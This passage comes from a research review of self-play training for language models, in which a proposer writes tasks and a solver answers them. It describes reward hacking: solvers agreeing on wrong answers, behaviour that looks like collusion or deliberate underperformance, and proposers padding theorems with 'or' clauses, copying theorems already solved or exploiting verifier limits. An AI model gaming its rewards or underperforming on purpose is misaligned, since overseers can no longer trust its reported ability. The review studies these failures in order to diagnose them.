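| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Untrained model* | | | *about 0.14* | *about 0.53* |

In Python, the filter mattered far more than either reward. A solver rewarded only for agreement learned nearly as much with the filter as one rewarded for right answers, but every solver trained without the filter ended up far worse than the untrained model. The paper gives one figure per combination and no spread across runs, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.71 may be chance, but the difference between 0.67 and 0.01 is much too large for that. The filtered runs also improved at two related tasks, predicting a program's input and writing code, while the unfiltered runs collapsed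 on both.

Surprisingly, even solvers rewarded for the real output collapsed. *Survive or Collapse* attributes this to programs that have no single output. For example, Python may print a set of words in a different order each time it runs, so the stored answer is only one of several possible outputs. Other programs depended on side effects or on how Python displays decimals. As such programs filled the pool, the reward became a worse measure of whether the solver had reasoned correctly. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but it is less clear why accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost nothing.

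### When every attempt agrees on a wrong answer

Solvers with the agreement reward collapsed in a different way. Without the filter, the average agreement reward minus the share of correct answers reached almost 1, its maximum, within about 200 steps. The solver was giving the same answer in nearly every attempt, and that answer was nearly always wrong.

Suppose that seven of the 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, five give the right answer, and the other four are all different. Each attempt with the shared wrong answer receives a reward of 0.44, each with the right answer 0.31, and each of the others 0.06. The average over all 16 attempts is 0.30, so GRPO makes the shared wrong answer more likely and barely changes the probability of the right one. If this continues, the most common answer displaces the others. Once all 16 attempts agree, the solver stops learning from that task.

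The agreement reward can also be higher on a meaningless task than on a good one. When a program has a definite output, attempts that work through the code make different mistakes. If ten of 16 attempts are right and the other six each make a different mistake, the average reward is 0.41. But if the program has no definite output, the solver can still give the same stock answer every time and earn 1. Bad tasks can therefore have a large influence on training under this reward. *Survive or Collapse* bases this argument on the gap between agreement and accuracy, averaged over all tasks, so it doesn't directly compare ambiguous programs with clear ones.

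### Why the collapse resembles collusion

The paper gives the proposer's reward as the plain failure rate, without Absolute Zero's rule that an unsolved task earns nothing. Suppose the proposer's reward is based on the real output and the solver's on agreement among its attempts. If all attempts agree on the right answer, the solver earns 1 and the proposer earns 0. If they all agree on a wrong answer, both earn 1, so their combined reward rises from 1 to 2.

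The solver's own reward is enough to explain its failures. It earns the same amount for agreement whether the answer is right or wrong, and it receives no share of the proposer's reward. Its failures also raise the proposer's reward, so someone who saw only the rewards might conclude that the solver was failing on purpose to help the proposer. They fit the definition of going easy if the network could still solve some of the tasks. Under Absolute Zero's rule, a task with only wrong answers would earn the proposer nothing, but the solver's incentive to settle on a wrong answer would be just as strong.

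When the filter was off and the solver was rewarded for agreement, the collapse came sooner if the proposer's reward used the real output than if it used the proposer's own claim. *Survive or Collapse* calls this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. The paper argues that a proposer with access to the real output writes clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver reaches full agreement most quickly on these. Because the solver's reward ignores the real output, the proposer does nothing to make that agreement correct.

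This explanation seems incomplete, because the filter also supplies the solver with clean programs, yet accuracy with the same two rewards was 0.67 when the filter was on. The reward formula suggests another possibility, that a proposer judged by real outputs might fill an unfiltered pool with ambiguous programs sooner. If a program's output changes from run to run, the solver can rarely match the stored output, so this proposer earns close to the maximum reward for it. The paper doesn't test this possibility.

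### A language without ambiguous programs

The second experiment used a language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, if *x* is 2 and *y* is 3, `MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, y))` gives 6. Every expression the interpreter accepts gives exactly one whole number. The researchers designed the language so that the model could not rely on patterns it had learned in pretraining.

Here, without the filter, solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting accuracy, at 0.50 and 0.58. This supports the claim that ambiguous programs caused their collapse in Python. Solvers rewarded for agreement still fell to 0.38 and 0.18, so they can settle on wrong answers even when every task has a correct one.

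The results in this language give the paradox less support. The solver scored 0.38 with the proposer that used real outputs and 0.18 with the one that used its own claims. Each score comes from 150 test problems, so chance could easily move it by a few points, but probably not by 20. The paper describes the paradox as a difference in speed rather than in final accuracy, and reports that difference only for Python.

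### A filter that lets some bad tasks through

Real filters make mistakes, so the researchers also tried letting a fixed share of rejected programs into the pool. The proposer's reward was based on its own claims, and the solver's reward was based on agreement. Accuracy in Python was 0.674 with a strict filter, 0.668 when 5% of rejected programs got through, 0.651 at 20%, and 0.004 at 40%.

The collapse did not show in a broader test average because that average included other kinds of task. When 40% of rejected programs got through, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks was a much earlier warning sign, rising from 0.16 to 0.44 when only 5% of rejected programs got through.

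In another run, the filter was strict for the first 150 steps and then let 5% through. This run kept pace with the strict one until step 400, but by step 500 its accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. Oddly, a 5% leak did more harm when it started late than when it was there from the beginning, which may be partly due to differences between runs.

Absolute Zero has always used this kind of filter, so the unfiltered results don't describe its normal training. They are more relevant to R-Zero and OpenSIR, which rely on majority votes.

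### Freezing the proposer

A proposer can go wrong as it learns. As a simple remedy, researchers freeze its weights while the solver continues to train.

Kwan and colleagues froze the proposer in OpenSIR and lost nearly all the benefit of training. Average accuracy on the mathematics tests was 25.89%, compared with 29.57% when both roles trained and 25.58% before training. On tests of general reasoning, the frozen-proposer version scored 14.27%, just below the untrained model's 14.31%.

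The frozen proposer's problems did not become too easy. The share of attempts that agreed with the most common answer averaged 64.56%, compared with 72.20% for the trained proposer, and it varied much more during training (±17.37 against ±4.49). Kwan and colleagues conclude that the proposer has to learn to keep the difficulty steady.

The problems' validity may matter as much as their difficulty. Human annotators checked 50 problems from each of three stages of ordinary training. Fewer than half of the problems from the start were valid, compared with 47 of the 50 from step 200. A proposer frozen at the start would presumably keep writing flawed problems at the original rate. Flawed problems tend to produce conflicting answers, so they could explain some of the lower agreement.

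Training the proposer added 1.4 points in Absolute Zero and 3.7 points on mathematics in OpenSIR. The models and tests differ, but freezing the proposer should lower scores less when an interpreter checks its tasks.

Chae and colleagues also froze the proposer in a 3-billion-parameter version of Absolute Zero. They report only the effect on entropy, which measures how varied a model's outputs are, and not the effect on the solver's accuracy. Entropy fell during ordinary self-play and stayed higher with a frozen proposer. They suggest that training both roles puts twice as much pressure on the shared network.

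Their tests of ordinary self-play suggest why variety matters. The trained models did better than the original ones when allowed a few attempts at each problem but slightly worse when allowed many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. These results fit the view that training mostly made the models more likely to give answers they could already produce.

### Fixed bugs and one-line bugs

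Wei and colleagues tested something close to a frozen proposer in Self-play SWE-RL. They collected bugs that a proposer had written in earlier self-play runs, removed duplicates and any that were invalid or unsolvable, and trained a model only to repair them. This model did worse on 1,231 real software problems than one trained with full self-play. Poor tasks are an unlikely explanation, because the bugs came from self-play.

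The researchers attribute full self-play's advantage to its changing supply of bugs. They also note that injecting bugs is useful practice, because the model has to find working tests and break the program in a meaningful way. The repair-only model got neither benefit, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

The injector drifted most clearly towards easy tasks when its prompt simply asked for a bug. It settled on trivial one-line edits, such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`. The solver still improved, but less than with the other prompts. Asking the injector to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with a prompt to undo past changes to the repository worked best.

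The one-line bugs more likely came from the model's existing tendency to make small edits than from the injector making bugs easy for a solver that shares its network, because the injector earns far more from bugs that the solver rarely repairs than from ones that it always repairs. The reward was probably too weak to change that tendency in a run of 150 steps. A 2026 report from a Stanford course also describes a collapse to easy problems, but its small scale makes it weak evidence.

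In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the difficulty reward with a reward of 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any invalid one, so the injector gained nothing by making the solver fail. Performance was almost the same. They suggest that a single solve rate is too noisy for the injector to learn what makes a bug hard.

Under the reward formula, a bug with a true success probability of 0.25 earns the injector an average of 0.37, and an easier bug with a probability of 0.4 earns 0.25. The difference is only 0.12, while chance alone gives the reward for the harder bug a standard deviation of about 0.45 with eight attempts. It would therefore take many bugs to establish which level of difficulty earns more.

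The injector kept learning even in the version without the difficulty reward. It shares weights with the solver, so repair practice changed it, and it was still trained on its own reward for valid bugs. The result is therefore consistent with the poorer performance of repair-only training. In this system, fresh bugs from a model that was still learning seem to have mattered more than rewarding the injector for difficulty. All these comparisons are rough, because the typical standard error on one of the two benchmarks is about 2 points.

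### A long run of theorem proving

Most self-play experiments with language models are fairly short. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* reports a much longer run, in which some problems appeared only late in training. The goal was to prove as many of 3,323 theorems in Lean as possible. The solver and the proposer, which the paper calls the conjecturer, started as copies of a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover and had separate weights.

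In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every target theorem. For each target the solver had not yet proved, the conjecturer wrote a related theorem meant to be easier, which the solver also attempted. The conjecturer's difficulty reward was one minus the solve rate on the related theorem, except that it was zero if no attempt succeeded or if the solve rate was among the top 30% in the batch.

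The system multiplied this reward by a score from a third copy of the model, the Guide, whose weights stayed fixed. The Guide rated each new theorem in three ways:

- relevance to the target theorem, from 0 to 5
- complexity of the conclusion, from 0 to 4
- redundancy, which was 1 if the theorem included unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise

If the complexity rating was 3 or 4, the Guide's score was zero. Otherwise it was

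$$\max\bigl(0,\; \text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})\bigr).$$

A theorem with a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions scores 6, but it scores 0 if its conclusion becomes a convoluted mix of unrelated statements.

The conjecturer produced such tangles when the researchers removed the Guide. After about 4 million generated outputs, it began producing long conclusions with many alternatives joined by "or". The share of theorems with an "or" in the conclusion rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% among the targets, and conclusions became nearly ten times as long. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

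Such a theorem could earn a high difficulty reward. To prove "A or B or C or D", the solver needs to prove only one of the four, so the theorem is more likely to be provable. But the solver must first find an alternative that follows from the assumptions, and many of its attempts may fail. The conjecturer can adjust the difficulty by adding alternatives without teaching any new mathematics, much like the tunnel-vision proposer that only makes its multiplications longer.

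Without the Guide, the solver had many more solvable theorems to train on, but it proved fewer targets. Judging the two versions by their number of hard but solvable tasks would therefore have favored the worse one.

To estimate where each method would end up, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

*C* is the number of outputs generated so far, *R*<sub>0</sub> is the starting share and *A* is the limit that the curve approaches. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the value of *C* at which the curve is halfway from *R*<sub>0</sub> to *A*, and *B* controls how quickly the curve approaches *A*.

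The fitted limit was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The 1.6-point difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in the fit. When the researchers fitted the curve to random halves of the data, the limit had a standard deviation of 1.1%. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the limit by 1.6%. The version with the Guide was ahead at every point in training, which is better evidence that the Guide helped. Still, the benefit was small compared with the large change in the theorems.

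### What the conjecturer needed

The researchers also trained the solver on the target theorems alone, without a conjecturer. Over 4 million outputs, this baseline never proved 1,346 of the targets. The full system went on to prove nearly 10% of those, although it generated twice as many outputs. Three simpler versions show which parts of the system mattered:

- Without the Guide, the system did much better than the baseline, despite the tangled theorems.
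- With a frozen conjecturer, it did better than the baseline but worse than the version without the Guide. The solver soon learned most of what the conjecturer could offer, and the number of useful new theorems fell.
- With a conjecturer that never saw the unsolved targets and earned only the difficulty reward, it did no better than the baseline.

The frozen conjecturer's theorems in Lean became too easy as the solver improved, whereas the frozen proposer in OpenSIR wrote problems that were harder and less consistent than the solver needed. In both systems, a proposer that kept learning did better, even when its reward led it to write some bad tasks.

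The conjecturer that never saw the targets is the closest of these to ordinary self-play with a difficulty reward. It produced many theorems that were difficult for the solver, but they didn't help with the targets. Its prompt asked for a theorem from any area of mathematics, and nothing in its reward favoured the areas where the solver needed help. Showing the conjecturer an unsolved target appears to have mattered more than having the Guide score its theorems, though the conjecturer that never saw the targets also lacked the Guide.

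A strict filter doesn't guarantee a steady supply of useful tasks either. In *Survive or Collapse*, the solver learned quickly from new programs for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old programs in the pool, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the pool. Letting some invalid programs through didn't help, because the main obstacle was finding programs of suitable difficulty.

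### A solver with too little variety

A solver can also stop the proposer from learning. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* first compared ways of training the solver. One was CISPO, which, like GRPO, scores the attempts at each problem against one another. With CISPO, the solver's entropy fell rapidly, so it gave nearly the same proof each time it attempted a given theorem.

Suppose one solver has a 50% chance of proving each of 100 theorems, while another always proves 50 of them and never proves the rest. Both prove half on average. With eight attempts per theorem, the first solver has a mix of successes and failures on about 99 theorems, and the second has a mix on none. Under a difficulty reward like Absolute Zero's, a proposer could earn some reward on almost every theorem with the first solver, but none with the second.

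Something similar happened with CISPO. Solve rates clustered at zero and one, the conjecturer received almost no reward, and it didn't learn to write better theorems. The fitted limit was essentially the same as for CISPO without self-play. The researchers had better results when they trained the solver only on correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half its attempts. This kept the solver's entropy stable, and the conjecturer learned to write theorems with a range of solve rates.

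When this failure occurs, the proposer loses its reward and the solver loses new tasks it could learn from. Both would gain if the solver kept some variety in its attempts, but neither role's reward includes that benefit.

### Repair tasks the solver never solved

In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that most self-generated repair tasks were too hard for the solver to learn from. The solver made four repair attempts on each of 63 injected bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 of them (74.6%), succeeded every time on 3, and had mixed results on 13, the only bugs it would have learned from under GRPO.

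Four failed attempts don't prove that a model can't repair a bug, so the researchers gave the 47 bugs to the teacher, a stronger model that was not being trained. In four attempts at each bug, the teacher repaired 17 of them at least once, including 9 that it repaired at least twice. Neither model repaired the other 30.

In a later set of bugs, the solver failed every attempt on 34.9% of the bugs when it had four attempts and on 32.1% when it had eight. Most of the unsolved bugs were probably far beyond this solver, even though every valid bug had a correct repair. If most had been within its ability, doubling the attempts should have reduced the share much more. For example, if the solver has a 20% chance of fixing a bug on each attempt, the chance that every attempt fails drops from 41% with four attempts to 17% with eight.

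When the solver fails every attempt at a task and the teacher succeeds in at least half of its own, Liang and colleagues train the solver on the teacher's successful repairs. The solver then tries the task again. The task is used for reinforcement learning if some of the new attempts succeed and others fail, and if the teacher's success rate is higher than the solver's. In a small test of the first step, the solver afterwards fixed three of five previously unsolved bugs in some attempts but not in others.

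The injector earns a reward if its bug qualifies for either kind of training. As with PAIRED's second agent, the teacher's success shows that a task is possible, so the injector gains nothing from a bug that neither model repairs. This reward seems to have pushed the injector towards easier bugs. The share of bugs that the solver repaired every time rose from 8.7% with a frozen injector to 24.0% with a trained one, although such bugs earn no reward. These percentages fit 2 of 23 bugs and 6 of 25, so the rise could easily be chance. It is also plausible that bugs that suit the teacher are easier for the solver.

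After its final round in the main comparison, SWE-growth solved 31.7% of the problems on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software issues. Ordinary self-play reached 29.1%, or 29.9% with demonstrations from the same teacher, and the untrained model scored 27.7%. SWE-growth changes both the choice of training tasks and the injector's reward, so the comparison can't show how much the reward contributed. The training was also very small, and one round used only 36 examples for imitation and nine groups of attempts for reinforcement learning.

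### Formal verification as a remedy

Wilf and colleagues deal with unreliable checking by having the solver write programs in Verus, a system for proving Rust programs correct. The proposer writes a specification, which states what inputs the program must accept and what must be true of its output. The solver writes the program and anything else the proof needs.

Formal verification rules out the false agreement in *Survive or Collapse*, because a wrong program can't earn a reward by matching other wrong programs. The system removes duplicate specifications and checks that their conditions are well formed before the solver sees them.

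The method worked well with a 3-billion-parameter model. On a set of basic programming problems that Wilf and colleagues kept out of training, the solver succeeded on its first attempt 25.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for a solver trained in the same way but without newly proposed problems. On a second set, the figures were 16.2% and 11.0%, and all four are averages over five runs. The proposer in this system earns no reward, so the results don't show how formal verification would work with a proposer that learns to maximise a reward.

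The verifier checks a program against its specification but can't check whether the specification describes a worthwhile task. Suppose a proposer writes a specification for a sorting program but requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. Removing duplicate tasks and checking the form of the conditions would not catch the mistake.

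The long run in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* shows that reliable proof checking is not enough to keep a rewarded proposer useful. Although Lean accepts only valid proofs, the proposer still filled its theorems with pointless alternatives. In CompassPlay's theorem-proving experiment, which also used Lean, the proposer learned to copy theorems that the solver had already proved.

Formal verifiers can also reject correct programs, because they can't prove some true statements automatically. A low solve rate may then reflect the verifier's limits instead of the task's difficulty. Wilf and colleagues avoid penalising the solver for such rejections by training it only on programs that the verifier accepts. But a proposer with a difficulty reward could still earn more from these rejections, by writing specifications for which the solver's programs are usually correct but the verifier usually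 can't prove it.
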